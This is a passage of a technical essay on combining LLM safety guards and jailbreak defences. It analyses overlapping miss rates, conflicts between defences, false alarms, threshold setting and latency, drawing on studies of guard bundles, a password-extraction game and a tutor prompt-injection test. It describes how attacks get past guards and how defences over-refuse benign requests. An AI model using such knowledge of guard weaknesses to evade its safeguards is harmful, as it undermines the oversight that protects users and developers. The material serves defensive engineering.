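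The number of possible patterns of verdicts doubles with each added guard. Ten guards have 1,024 patterns, and most of them would have too few examples for a reliable decision. A developer could instead fit a simpler rule, such as comparing a weighted sum of the guards' scores with a threshold.

### What single miss rates can predict

Under the any-rule, an attack gets past two guards only if both miss it. If their miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the misses are independent, the combined miss rate is $m_1m_2$. In the example, the filter misses 35% of attacks and the guard model misses 25%, so the combined miss rate would be 8.75% if the misses were independent, but it is actually 10%.

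Without independence, the combined miss rate $M$ can be anywhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\;m_1+m_2-1)\;\le\;M\;\le\;\min(m_1,m_2)$$

The upper bound holds because any attack that gets past both guards gets past the better one. The lower bound matters only for weak guards. If one misses 70% of attacks and the other 60%, the miss rates add up to 130%, so at least 30% of attacks must get past both. For the filter and the guard model, the range is 0% to 25%, which is too wide to help the developer much.

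To calculate how many attacks get past both defences, we need to know how often the second misses attacks that the first has missed. Out of every 100 attacks, the filter misses 35, and the guard model misses 10 of those 35. That is a miss rate of 29%, compared with the guard model's 25% across all attacks. Multiplying 35% by 29% gives the correct combined miss rate of 10%.

### Overlap among measured guards

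Luo and Han published results for single guards and for many sets of them, so we can compare the sets with the independent prediction. The table below shows the share of the original attack success that remains, calculated from their relative risk reductions. The second column is the upper bound, and the third is the product of the single guards' figures.

| Guards | Best single guard leaves | Independence predicts | Measured |
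| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output: Llama Guard, WildGuard | 29.2% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Output: WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 29.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Output: Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 29.2% | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| Output: the same three and XGuard | 29.2% | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| Input: PromptGuard, WildGuard | 20.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Input: PromptGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 29.9% | 13.8% | 17.7% |
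| Input: perplexity filter, PromptGuard | 46.0% | 37.2% | 30.4% |
| Input: perplexity filter, gpt-oss-safeguard | 29.9% | 24.2% | 23.6% |

Used alone, Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner reduce risk by 67.0%, 70.8% and 67.2%. Together they reduce it by 86.7%, compared with the 96.8% expected if they were independent, so the remaining risk is about four times the prediction.

Most of the shortfall comes from the third guard, GuardReasoner. Llama Guard and WildGuard leave 16.3% of the original attack success, and adding GuardReasoner lowers this to 13.3%. GuardReasoner removes about two thirds of attack success on its own, but only 18% of what the other two leave. The three guards tend to miss the same attacks, as might be expected, since all are language models trained to recognise harmful exchanges.

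The perplexity filter does better than the product predicts when paired with PromptGuard, and about as well as predicted when paired with gpt-oss-safeguard. Nearly all of the filter's effect is on attacks that use one unreadable optimised string. It still adds 15.6 points to PromptGuard's 54.0%, so PromptGuard must miss most of those attacks. The filter ignores meaning, so it can catch attacks that a classifier trained on examples misses.

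However, a pair with low overlap can still protect poorly. The perplexity filter and PromptGuard together leave 30.4%, while PromptGuard and WildGuard, which overlap more, leave 13.3%. The two pairs lower the AlpacaEval score by similar amounts (9.1% and 9.6%). A developer should compare how much of the remaining risk each candidate removes, which depends on both its strength and its overlap with the guards already in the bundle.

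Placing guards at different stages doesn't make them independent either. The utility bundle has two input guards and two output guards. Their four separate figures multiply to 1.3%, but the measured figure for the bundle is 5.4%, again about four times as much. For the four output guards in the table, the ratio is between four and five.

### Why the product is only a rough guide

These comparisons illustrate overlap but don't test independence, because Luo and Han's figures are averages over five attacks and two target models. Suppose two guards each stop every attack of one kind and 40% of another, and their errors within each kind are independent. With equal numbers of both kinds, each guard misses 30% on average, and multiplying those averages predicts that the pair will miss 9%. Together they actually miss none of the first kind and 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the second, or 18% overall. This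 is twice the prediction only because the second kind is hard for both guards. Multiplying the rates for each attack separately and then averaging would avoid this error.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. A goal counts as achieved if any of 5 to 80 attempts succeeds. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of attempts independently, and the target model always complies. With either guard alone, the attacker achieves 41% of goals within five attempts, and multiplying the two rates gives 17%. But with both guards in place, the attacker has to get past both in the same attempt, which has a 1% chance each time, so 4.9% of goals succeed. The lower bound can fail for the same reason, since an attacker may beat each guard at some point without ever beating both at once.

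This second effect is weaker when the attacker resends the same text, because an input guard usually gives the same verdict each time. A real test of independence would need every guard's verdict on every attempt.

### Three defences against the same attacks

Pfister and colleagues came closer to such a test. Players of their game attack one defence at a time, so the researchers resubmitted the last prompt of each session to three defences. One checks for substrings such as "password" in the request or reply, another uses a language model to judge whether the exchange is an attack, and the third is a long, strict system prompt. The researchers left out prompts that a weaker system prompt had already stopped.

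Of the remaining attacks, 87% were blocked by at least one of the three defences, but only 14.5% were blocked by all three. About 72% were therefore blocked by some of the defences but not by others. Pfister and colleagues conclude that the defences catch different attacks and that combining them improves security.

The choice of prompts probably exaggerates the difference. When a player won a session, the last prompt had usually just beaten one of the three defences, so all three were unlikely to block it on a second run. The researchers also left out prompts that the weaker system prompt stopped, which removed easy attacks that all three defences might have blocked. However, they recognised blocks by typical refusal phrases, so some of the 13% of prompts that got past every defence may not have revealed the password.

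In the last level of the game, players also faced all three defences together, after beating each one separately. The paper reports that 2.9%, 6.3% and 6.4% of them won in its three versions of the application. Each percentage is the share of all players who solved the last level divided by the share who had passed the earlier levels, so the denominator seems to include people who stopped before trying the last level. The combined defences look weaker in the paper's table of session results, where players won between 0% and 42% of last-level sessions, depending on the version and the model. Even 42% is a large drop for players who had all beaten the separate defences, though some of these figures come from few sessions.

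The language-model checker was weaker than Pfister and colleagues expected. In the general chatbot version with GPT-3.5, players beat it in 85% of sessions. They suggest that one reason is that the checker used the same model as the application, so it was vulnerable to the same attacks. They also found that the examples in its instructions helped little against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Developers who build a checker from the target model to save effort can expect the two to share weaknesses.

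### What an optimised rule gained

Three defences give eight patterns of verdicts and $2^8=256$ possible rules. Pfister and colleagues searched all of them for the rule with the highest $V$, using the resubmitted attacks and their 60 legitimate prompts designed to look suspicious.

| $\lambda$ | Any-rule | All-rule | Best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
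| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The any-rule blocks 87% of the attacks but lets through 62% of the legitimate prompts. The all-rule lets through 99% of the legitimate prompts but blocks 15% of the attacks. The best rule at $\lambda=0.75$ is a compromise between the two. For example, it allows requests that only the substring check or only the language-model checker flags.

The gains of 0.04 and 0.07 over the better simple rule may not carry over to new requests, because the researchers seem to have chosen and scored the rule on the same data. On that data, the best of 256 rules can't do worse than either simple rule. With 60 prompts, moving one prompt to a different pattern changes that pattern's share by 1.7 percentage points. At $\lambda=0.75$, this shifts the share of attacks needed to justify blocking by 5 percentage points.

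The gains also depend on the suspicious prompts. With GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, the three defences together wrongly refused only about 2% of ordinary chat prompts. At that rate, the any-rule would score about 0.95 at $\lambda=0.75$, and a better rule could add less than 0.02. An optimised rule is therefore most useful for applications whose legitimate requests often resemble attacks.

Some rules for combining defences are also awkward to run with a strict system prompt, which changes what the model writes instead of giving a separate verdict. If the prompt makes the model refuse a request that the rule allows, the application needs another reply from a copy of the model without the prompt. The any-rule avoids this because a refusal at any point can stand.

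### Combining verdicts over a session

An application can also combine verdicts from several requests. Pfister and colleagues took successful sessions in which none of the three defences blocked the final prompt, and ran all the earlier prompts from those sessions through the defences. With all three in place, ending the session after three blocked requests would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

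This works because attackers rarely find a successful wording on the first try, and their failed attempts reveal who the attackers are. Guards that all miss the final prompt can therefore still be useful if they catch earlier drafts. The replay can't show how the players would have behaved if they had known about the limit. An attacker who can open a new account could also start again.

The limit also affects legitimate users, who may trigger the defences several times in a long conversation. The best limit therefore depends on $\lambda$. Using the suspicious prompts as user requests, the researchers found that the best limit at $\lambda=0.4$ was two blocked requests.

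### When one defence changes another's input

The upper bound on the combined miss rate no longer holds if a defence rewrites text or changes how the target model behaves.

In Luo and Han's tests, the combined effect of two input modifications differed with the order in which they were applied. The self-reminder, a safety instruction, reduced risk by 18.1% alone. ICD, which shows the model examples of refusing harmful requests, reduced it by 12.1%. If their effects were independent, the two together would reduce risk by 28.0%. Applying the self-reminder first reduced it by 21.9%, while applying ICD first reduced it by 30.5%, slightly more than the sum of the two separate reductions. The target models' replies included some randomness, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Applying ICD first also lowered the AlpacaEval score more, by 13.9% compared with 9.7%.

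A rewriting defence can make attacks more successful. SmoothLLM sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt to the model and uses the majority outcome to choose a reply. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adding it raised the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 30.3%. The alterations may have made some harmful requests harder for the target model to recognise, but the averages alone don't show the cause.

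Wang and colleagues list advice on combining defences among their contributions, but the June 2025 version of their paper reports no experiment that runs several guards together. Their results are still relevant because even a single guard works alongside the target model's safety training. The results suggest that output guards partly duplicate the model's own refusals.

An invented example shows why this makes an output guard's pass rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 attacks and complies with 40. An output guard passes all 60 refusals, which contain nothing harmful, and catches 34 of the 40 harmful replies. The guard looks weak, with a pass rate of 66%, because most of the attacks it passes had already failed. Multiplying that pass rate by the model's 40% compliance rate gives a predicted ASR of 26.4%, but the actual ASR is 6%.

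Other conflicts are easier to foresee. If an input modification appends an unreadable optimised string and a perplexity filter then checks the prompt, the filter may block every request, including legitimate ones. Running the filter first prevents this, and Luo and Han place input guards before input modifications. They also exclude bundles combining their two optimised strings, DPP and RPO, because both do the same job at the end of the prompt. In the recruiter's tool, a step that paraphrases or shortens the CV could remove the tags that mark it as data.

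### Checking for conflicts without running the bundle

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tried to predict such conflicts by reasoning about how each defence works. They studied machine-learning defences in general, including protections against altered inputs, poisoned training data, privacy leaks and model theft. Testing every combination takes a lot of computation, so they wanted a quick check that leaves the defences unmodified.

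They say two defences conflict when the later one either removes something the earlier one relies on or overwrites the changes it made. As an example of the first cause, an owner may watermark a model by training it to give a secret response to a particular pattern, so that a stolen copy can be recognised. This watermark is technically a backdoor, so a later defence against backdoors may erase it.

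An older rule of thumb allowed two defences together only if they acted at different stages (before, during or after training). Def\Con, the method that Duddu and colleagues propose, replaces this with a few questions about each ordered pair:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If so, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or all the training data. They are compatible when it changes only particular records or outputs, or nothing.
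2. If they act at different stages, does the earlier defence make use of a weakness, as a watermark uses a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
3. If it does, does the later defence protect against that weakness, even unintentionally? If so, they conflict.

For larger bundles, Def\Con checks pairs and tries different orders within each stage. It discards any order that contains a conflicting pair, and reports a conflict if no order works or if defences from different stages clash.

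Duddu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on conflicting combinations with the accuracy on compatible ones, so random guessing scores about 50%. Def\Con scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier studies and 86% on 30 combinations that the researchers tested themselves. The older rule scored 40% and 36%, worse than guessing. The 86% is the fairer figure for Def\Con because the researchers had refined it using earlier studies.

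Cases in their survey show why such reasoning still needs testing. Privacy-protecting training limits the influence of individual records, so it should suppress watermarks hidden in the training data. In one experiment the watermarks survived, apparently because the marked records were too ordinary for the training to suppress. Settings can also affect the outcome. Training a model to resist altered inputs usually weakens a watermark, but in another study a watermark that used larger alterations remained effective.

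Def\Con checks only whether each defence still works, not how the combination affects the model's usefulness, so a model could give poor answers even if its bundle passes every check. The experiments also used image classifiers for clothing and faces, so the 86% is weak evidence about guards and prompts for language models.

Def\Con also doesn't measure overlap. Two copies of the same guard would pass the check, since neither changes what the other does, but the second copy would add no protection. Checking pairs for conflicts doesn't estimate the protection from a larger set, such as the three output guards that left four times the predicted risk.

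Luo and Han later measured combinations of jailbreak defences directly, in what they believe is the first systematic study within and across stages. A developer could use both approaches, starting with questions like Def\Con's to rule out a bad order, such as a perplexity filter after a defence that adds an unreadable string, before testing it on any attacks. The developer could then start with the strongest remaining guard and add whichever one catches the most of the attacks still getting through. But if 16 of 100 attacks get through the first two guards and a third guard catches three of them, that is weak evidence that the third guard helps, and the developer needs to test it on more attacks of the kinds that get through before adopting it.

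## False alarms and loss of answer quality

A third guard that catches a few more attacks will probably also block some legitimate requests that the first two allow. If a single guard is enough to block a request, adding another that only blocks requests cannot lower the false-positive rate. A developer needs to know how much each guard adds to that rate, and how many legitimate users are refused an answer for each extra attack stopped.

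### How false alarms add up

Suppose two guards wrongly block 3% and 2% of legitimate requests. Together they block 5% if they never make the same mistake, and 3% if the first guard also makes all of the second's mistakes. If their errors are independent, they block 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.9%. When the guards block many of the same requests, the second adds fewer false alarms but also less protection.

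In tests by Pfister and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini, the substring check refused 14 of 59 legitimate prompts designed to look suspicious, the strict system prompt refused 7, and the language-model checker refused 1. All three together refused 19, fewer than the sum of their separate counts, 22. With GPT-4, the combination refused 15 of 57 prompts, the same number as the substring check alone. These counts are only a rough measure of how often the defences refuse the same prompts, because the strict prompt changes the replies that the other two defences check.

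Over a conversation, even a 1% chance of blocking each message would interrupt about 18% of 20-message sessions if the errors were independent.

In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because a user who writes about passwords once is likely to do so again. Suppose they all fall on one user in 20, whose messages each have a 20% chance of being blocked. The average false alarm rate is still 1%, but the bundle now interrupts only about 5% of sessions.

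Clustering has the opposite effect on a rule that closes a session after three blocked messages. The rule would close about 0.1% of legitimate 20-message sessions if errors were independent, but about 4% in the clustered example, all from the users among whom the errors cluster. Pfister and colleagues assumed independence when they estimated how much such limits affect legitimate users, because their legitimate prompts were single messages, so they may have underestimated the effect.

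### The price of one more blocked attack

Attacks are usually a small share of traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than blocked attacks. Suppose a developer is choosing between two bundles for an application that receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| | Blocks 95% of attacks, 1% false positives | Blocks 99% of attacks, 3% false positives | Difference |
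| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks stopped, of 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 40 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 29,970 | 19,980 |

The stricter bundle blocks about 500 more legitimate requests than the other bundle for each extra attack it stops. Its average of 30 legitimate requests blocked per attack stopped doesn't show this, because the other bundle would also have stopped most of those attacks.

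If a false alarm costs the developer $2, the stricter bundle is worth using only if a successful attack costs more than about $1,000, because the bundle causes about 500 false alarms for each attack it stops. If one request in a hundred were an attack, it would cause about 50 false alarms per attack stopped, and the break-even cost would fall to about $100. These figures assume that the target model would not have refused any of the 40 attacks by itself. If it would have refused half of them, the 500 false alarms would rise to about 1,000 for each successful attack prevented.

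That trade-off may be justified for an agent that can pay invoices or send out company files, but it is hard to justify for a chatbot whose worst likely failure is swearing.

The developer can also reduce the harm each false alarm does. For example, the recruiter's tool could still score a suspicious CV but lose its permission to send email, or a second guard could check a flagged request before the system refuses it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that adds such a second check for Anthropic's Claude models. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, but the system refused only 0.05% of requests, so fewer than one in 100 of the first stage's alarms led to a refusal.

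When attacks are rare, it is also hard to predict a guard's precision in an application from its precision in a test. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are attacks. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested 15 guardrails. One of them, a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa, had a precision of 97.8% on data like its training data and 53.3% on new datasets.

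Attacks were rarer in the new datasets (3.5% of prompts instead of 16%), but this explains only a small part of the fall in precision. The published figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. If it had stayed at 0.4%, precision would still have been about 89%. If one request in a thousand were an attack and the classifier performed as it did on the new data, its precision would be about 3%.

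### Eleven defences on six models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* measured how often 11 defences let through unsafe requests and how much they hindered legitimate users. The researchers sent six small open models XSTest's unsafe prompts, its safe but suspicious-looking prompts, and ordinary prompts from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

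The table gives averages for the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and Self-Defend, in which the model first considers whether a request is harmful.

| | No defence | Self-Defend | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe requests accepted | 19% | 2% | 18% | 17% |
| Ordinary prompts fully refused | 2% | 27% | 44% | 3% |
| Borderline prompts fully refused | 5% | 43% | 17% | 9% |
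| School maths problems solved (three models) | 72% | 44% | 72% | 57% |
| Tokens written per ordinary prompt | 446 | 470 | 487 | 2,684 |

The table leaves out partial refusals because the study seems to count them differently from model to model. The paper mentions 1,000 ordinary prompts, but its percentages fit a sample of about 250. A sample of that size is still large enough to distinguish 2% from 27% or 44%.

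Self-Defend is the only one of the three defences that clearly reduced unsafe answers, and it did so by refusing many more requests of every kind. With SmoothLLM, the models wrote six times as many tokens as before and still accepted almost as many unsafe requests.

The study's unsafe prompts are plain harmful requests with no jailbreak applied. SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter are mainly meant to stop optimised strings, and the test contained none. The study is therefore useful evidence about the defences' side effects but weak evidence about how well they protect. Its advice to use SmoothLLM against advanced jailbreaks isn't based on its own experiments.

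### Perplexity filtering as a default

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* recommends simple rules such as perplexity filtering as "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because the filter preserves task accuracy and adds little overhead. On three models, accuracy in maths, health and law was the same with the filter as without it.

The refusal results contradict this recommendation. The filter raised full refusals of ordinary prompts from 2–3% to 43–45% on every model, but lowered acceptance of unsafe requests by only one percentage point on average. The exam questions are well-formed English, so the filter presumably let nearly all of them through. The accuracy results are therefore weak evidence of how the filter affects users who write short or untidy messages.

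The token counts support the same conclusion. The filter adds no text to a prompt, yet the average prompt grew from 42 to 52 tokens on one model, with similar increases on the others. The averages probably leave out refused prompts. If so, the filter mostly refuses short prompts, and the averages also understate its effect on average reply length, since refusals are short.

Zizzo and colleagues also found that a perplexity filter performed badly, though it raised fewer false alarms. Their figures imply that it flagged about 9% of attacks and 10% of legitimate prompts. On the new datasets, it caught about one attack in 376 and flagged about 15% of legitimate prompts.

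A developer might still want a perplexity filter against unreadable strings, since Luo and Han found that it stopped nearly all attacks that used one such string. But the threshold needs testing on the application's own traffic, and neither study supports using the filter as a default.

### Rankings that change with the model

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, ranked first on DeepSeek's model, where it cut the share of unsafe requests the model accepted from 18% to 8%. On Llama it ranked eleventh of the 12 options (including no defence), because it raised that share from 8% to 26%. It also ranked eleventh on Qwen.

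The self-reminder in Luo and Han's security bundle also had uneven effects, lowering acceptance from 8% to 3% on Llama but raising it from 18% to 21% on DeepSeek's model.

Self-Defend ranked first or second at blocking unsafe requests on every model, but its false-alarm rate varied between models. It fully refused 4% of ordinary prompts on Llama and 68% on Mistral. It left Llama's score on school maths unchanged, while Mistral's fell from 55% to 1%. A recommender that stores a single false-alarm rate for Self-Defend will therefore be badly wrong for some models.

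By contrast, the perplexity filter, which reads only the prompt, refused about the same share of ordinary prompts on every model.

### Worse answers without refusals

Pfister and colleagues looked for losses of answer quality that don't show up as refusals. They sent 1,000 ordinary prompts to models with no defence, with a one-line instruction to protect the password, and with a long, strict system prompt. They then compared the replies by length and by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and equals 1 when it finds no difference.

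| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median length with the short instruction, relative to no defence | 98% | 96% |
| Median length with the strict prompt, relative to no defence | 85% | 89% |
| Median similarity with the short instruction | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| Median similarity with the strict prompt | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Ordinary prompts wrongly refused with the strict prompt | 0.2% | 0.0% |

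With the strict prompt, GPT-4's median reply was 15% shorter, although the model wrongly refused only two prompts in a thousand. Shorter replies aren't necessarily worse, and some users may prefer them. The similarity figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much two replies from the same undefended model differ. The results show that the strict prompt changed ordinary answers, but a person or another judge has to compare the replies to decide whether they got worse.

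Questions with known answers give clearer evidence. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Qwen with PriorityGoal fully refused 1.2% of ordinary prompts, slightly fewer than with no defence, but its score on school maths problems fell from 80% to 2%. PriorityGoal's long instructions may have led the model to answer in a format the scoring program couldn't read. That would still be a serious fault in an application that passes the model's answers to other software.

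The self-reminder had a milder version of the same problem. On Llama it lowered the maths score from 81% to 48%, while full refusals of ordinary prompts rose from 1.6% to 2.8%. On Mistral the maths score fell by only one point. The study doesn't report how often the models refused the maths problems, so refusals could explain part of these losses.

### Ordinary and borderline prompts

The three combined defences that Pfister and colleagues tested wrongly refused a much larger share of the suspicious-looking prompts than of the ordinary ones.

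| Wrongly refused by the combined defences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompts | 11.0% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Borderline prompts | 42.0% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

The substring check blocks a borderline request for good ways to protect a password because it contains the word "password". Borderline prompts like this may be rare in a cooking application and common on an IT help desk. With the GPT-4 figures, the overall false alarm rate would be about 3% if they made up 5% of traffic, and 14% if they made up 50%. A developer can't get the rate for the application from either test alone, and different tests can even reverse a ranking, as happened with Luo and Han's efficiency bundle.

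A prompt that is borderline for one defence may be easy for another. XSTest's safe prompts are hard for guards that look for harmful content, but the perplexity filter in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* refused far fewer of them than of the ordinary prompts. The filter's difficult cases are more likely to be prompts with typing errors, fragments of code or unusual spellings. One example, from Pfister and colleagues' set, is a request for a spaghetti recipe, written with digits in place of letters.

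Zizzo and colleagues found that SmoothLLM also did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, a problem its original evaluation had not revealed. Developers should therefore write borderline prompts for each defence in the bundle, in addition to using a public set.

Tests of a defence bundle need to include questions from the application's own field. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, adding Llama Guard to Llama raised full refusals of ordinary prompts only from 1.6% to 2.8%. But accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten answers. Maths scores hardly changed. A developer of a medical assistant who tested only casual chat and maths would have missed the loss of accuracy on health questions.

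### Guards for a programming tutor

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compares defences for an application in which the attacker is often a student. The tutor should give hints, and an attack succeeds if it gets the tutor to give the full solution. A false alarm means a student who needs help doesn't get it.

Maiorano's own pipeline checks messages against 30 text patterns, marks the student's code as data and checks the structure of the reply. It also monitors for repeated attempts, but the test couldn't measure this because it used only single messages. The comparison included PromptGuard and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that used GPT-4.1 in this test to judge each message. The test had 369 attacks and 111 legitimate questions, all synthetic.

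| Defence | Attacks that got past | Legitimate questions blocked, of 111 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maiorano's pipeline | 46.3% | 0 |
| PromptGuard, threshold 0.031 | 38.5% | 4 |
| PromptGuard, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced setting | 0.0% | 18 |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 2.4% | 0 |

In the paper's separate test of settings, PromptGuard at a threshold of 0.05 and NeMo Guardrails at its permissive setting matched the pipeline by blocking no legitimate questions, and both stopped more attacks. The PromptGuard result contradicts Maiorano's claim that PromptGuard can't match the pipeline's result at any threshold. The pipeline appears to be the only defence without false alarms in the main comparison because that comparison uses PromptGuard at 0.031 and NeMo at its balanced setting. The pipeline's remaining advantages are its speed and, over NeMo, its lower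 cost per query.

Even with a count of zero in 111, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.7% (a one-sided 95% bound). Maiorano adjusted the patterns to avoid common student questions, so real students might trigger them more often. For instance, one pattern matches "give", "full" and "solution" in that order, so it would match "Don't give me the full solution, just a hint", a request the tutor should encourage.

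At the balanced setting, NeMo blocked 6 of 21 legitimate questions written in the style of a curious beginner, but only 1 of 22 in the style of someone testing the system's security. These counts are small, but the difference could matter because beginners may be the students least able to rephrase a blocked question.

Maiorano then sent the 171 attacks that had passed the pipeline to a tutor based on GPT-4.1. The model provider's own filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100, so an automatic check found no leaked solutions. Maiorano doesn't report what would have happened without the pipeline to the 198 attacks it blocked. If the provider's filter and the tutor would have stopped those too, then the pipeline prevented no leaks on this test, and any false alarms from an added guard would have come with no extra protection.

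### Setting a threshold from logged traffic

A guard threshold chosen on someone else's data may give a different false-positive rate in the developer's application, so the developer should set it using legitimate requests from that application.

A safe way to collect requests for measuring false alarms is to run the guard for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and log the requests with its scores. For an output guard, the log also needs the replies. If an older guard is already blocking requests, the log should include the blocked requests as well. Otherwise it will leave out many of the legitimate requests that are hard for guards to classify.

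The log will contain some attacks, which the developer needs to remove. Suppose it has 100,000 requests, including 100 attacks with the highest scores, and the developer will accept a 0.1% false-positive rate. If the developer treated every request as legitimate, those 100 attacks would use up the whole allowance, and the threshold would be set just below them. The guard would then miss lower-scoring attacks that it could have caught within the limit. Reviewing the few hundred highest-scoring requests by hand should fix most of the problem.

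Next, the developer sorts the remaining requests by score. With 10,000 legitimate requests and a 1% limit, the simplest threshold blocks the top 100. But the true rate could easily be a little above 1%. To be 95% confident that it is below the limit, the developer should block at most 83. With 300 requests, even one false alarm would be too many. These figures assume that the requests are independent, so the developer should avoid taking many from the same user.

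The tutor study shows the risk of setting a threshold on a small sample. Maiorano set PromptGuard's threshold on a separate fifth of the data, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 1%, but got 3.6% on the rest. That fifth probably contained about 28 legitimate questions, so a single false positive would have put the rate at 3.6%, above the target. A threshold that gives no false positives on 28 questions could still have a true false-positive rate of 10%.

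When a bundle has several guards, the limit should apply to the whole bundle. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers tried combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the full system within its limits.

The classifiers were allowed to raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn chats and 5 points on a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse unnecessarily. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 points. Someone who saw only the 5-point limit would have expected a much larger increase in normal use.

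Before switching on blocking, the developer should check the threshold on later traffic that wasn't used to choose it, and count false alarms separately for important groups of users. The developer should then run attacks at that threshold. If too many get through, lowering the threshold would push false alarms over the limit, so the developer needs a better guard or a control that doesn't judge text, such as removing the email tool. The developer should also recheck the scores when the guard or the traffic changes. For an output guard, they need rechecking whenever the target model changes too, because the replies being scored will be different.

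## Latency and compute

A guard can make users wait and costs money to run, even if it never blocks a legitimate request. The delay depends on how long each guard takes and whether the application runs the guards one after another, all at once, or only when an earlier guard finds something suspicious.

### Series, parallel and cascade

If the guards take $t_1,\dots,t_n$ seconds, a request that passes all of them waits

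$$t_1+t_2+\dots+t_n\ \text{in series},\qquad \max(t_1,\dots,t_n)\ \text{in parallel}.$$

Running guards in series and stopping at the first block saves time only on blocked requests. A legitimate request has to pass every guard, so its delay is the sum of their latencies in any order. Running the guards in parallel cuts the delay to that of the slowest one, but uses compute for every guard on every request. Input guards can also run while the target model starts its reply. A 300 ms guard then adds no delay if the model needs 400 ms to produce its first word. The application has to hold back the text and any tool calls until the guard finishes.

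In a cascade, a fast check runs on every request and a slow one runs only on those that the fast check flags. If the checks take times $t_1$ and $t_2$ and the fast check flags a share $p$ of requests, the average delay is $t_1+p\,t_2$. With a 20 ms check on all requests and a 600 ms check on 5% of them, the average is 20 + 0.05 × 600 = 50 ms, compared with 620 ms if both checks ran one after the other on every request. But each flagged request takes 620 ms, which neither the average nor the 95th percentile shows. When attacks are rare, most flagged requests are legitimate, so the long waits fall mainly on users who ask borderline questions.

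Running guards in parallel can make slow requests more common. If each of four guards is slow 1% of the time and the slowdowns are independent, about 4% of requests ($1-0.99^4$) meet at least one slow guard. Suppose a guard normally takes 50 ms and takes 1 second when slow. One guard then averages about 60 ms, but four in parallel average 87 ms, so a developer who uses the largest of the guards' averages will underestimate the bundle's average delay. If all four run on one server and slow down together, the share of slow requests stays closer to 1%.

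### The first visible word

A chatbot usually shows its reply while the model is still generating it. An output guard that checks only complete replies prevents this, because the application must withhold all the text until the check is finished. Suppose a model produces its first token after 0.3 seconds and another every 20 ms, so a 300-token reply is complete after about 6.3 seconds. A guard that then takes 0.1 seconds adds little to the total response time, but the user waits 6.4 seconds to see any text instead of 0.3.

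A streaming guard checks the reply while the model is still writing it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks one sentence at a time. The application buffers each sentence and shows it once the guard has approved it, while the model writes the next one. In the example above, a 20-token first sentence would appear after about 0.8 seconds. Later sentences cause no further pauses as long as the guard checks each one faster than the model writes the next.

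Other guards check every token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the guard's time per decision by the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the guard finishes each check before the next token is due. Otherwise, the text appears at roughly the guard's speed, so a guard that needs 30 ms per token would stretch the six-second reply to about nine seconds.

Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm, since one flag at any point can stop the reply. On Yu and colleagues' benchmark, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 95.4% on complete replies. When it checked the same kind of replies after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. A guard's false-positive rate on complete replies is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour during streaming. SentGuard, which the researchers trained on partial replies, flagged 7.4%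 of safe replies across five benchmarks and detected 90.5% of unsafe ones within two sentences.

Without a buffer, the user may read the harmful part of a reply before the guard stops it. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* predicts at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreaks, the system failed to block 3.3%, and it blocked another 1.2% only after harmful information had appeared. During the project's public red-teaming, a fault in the deployment let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Developers should test both the guard and the code that stops the text.

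### Measured delays

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) timed 22 guard configurations on sets of legitimate prompts and sets of attacks. The table shows some of the average times.

| Guard | Legitimate prompts | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enkrypt AI's iad-v3 | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |
| Enkrypt AI's hosted service | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.07 s | 0.07 s |
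| Llama Guard | 1.54 s | 0.96 s |
| think-guard | 3.69 s | 0.52 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 1.27 s | 1.47 s |
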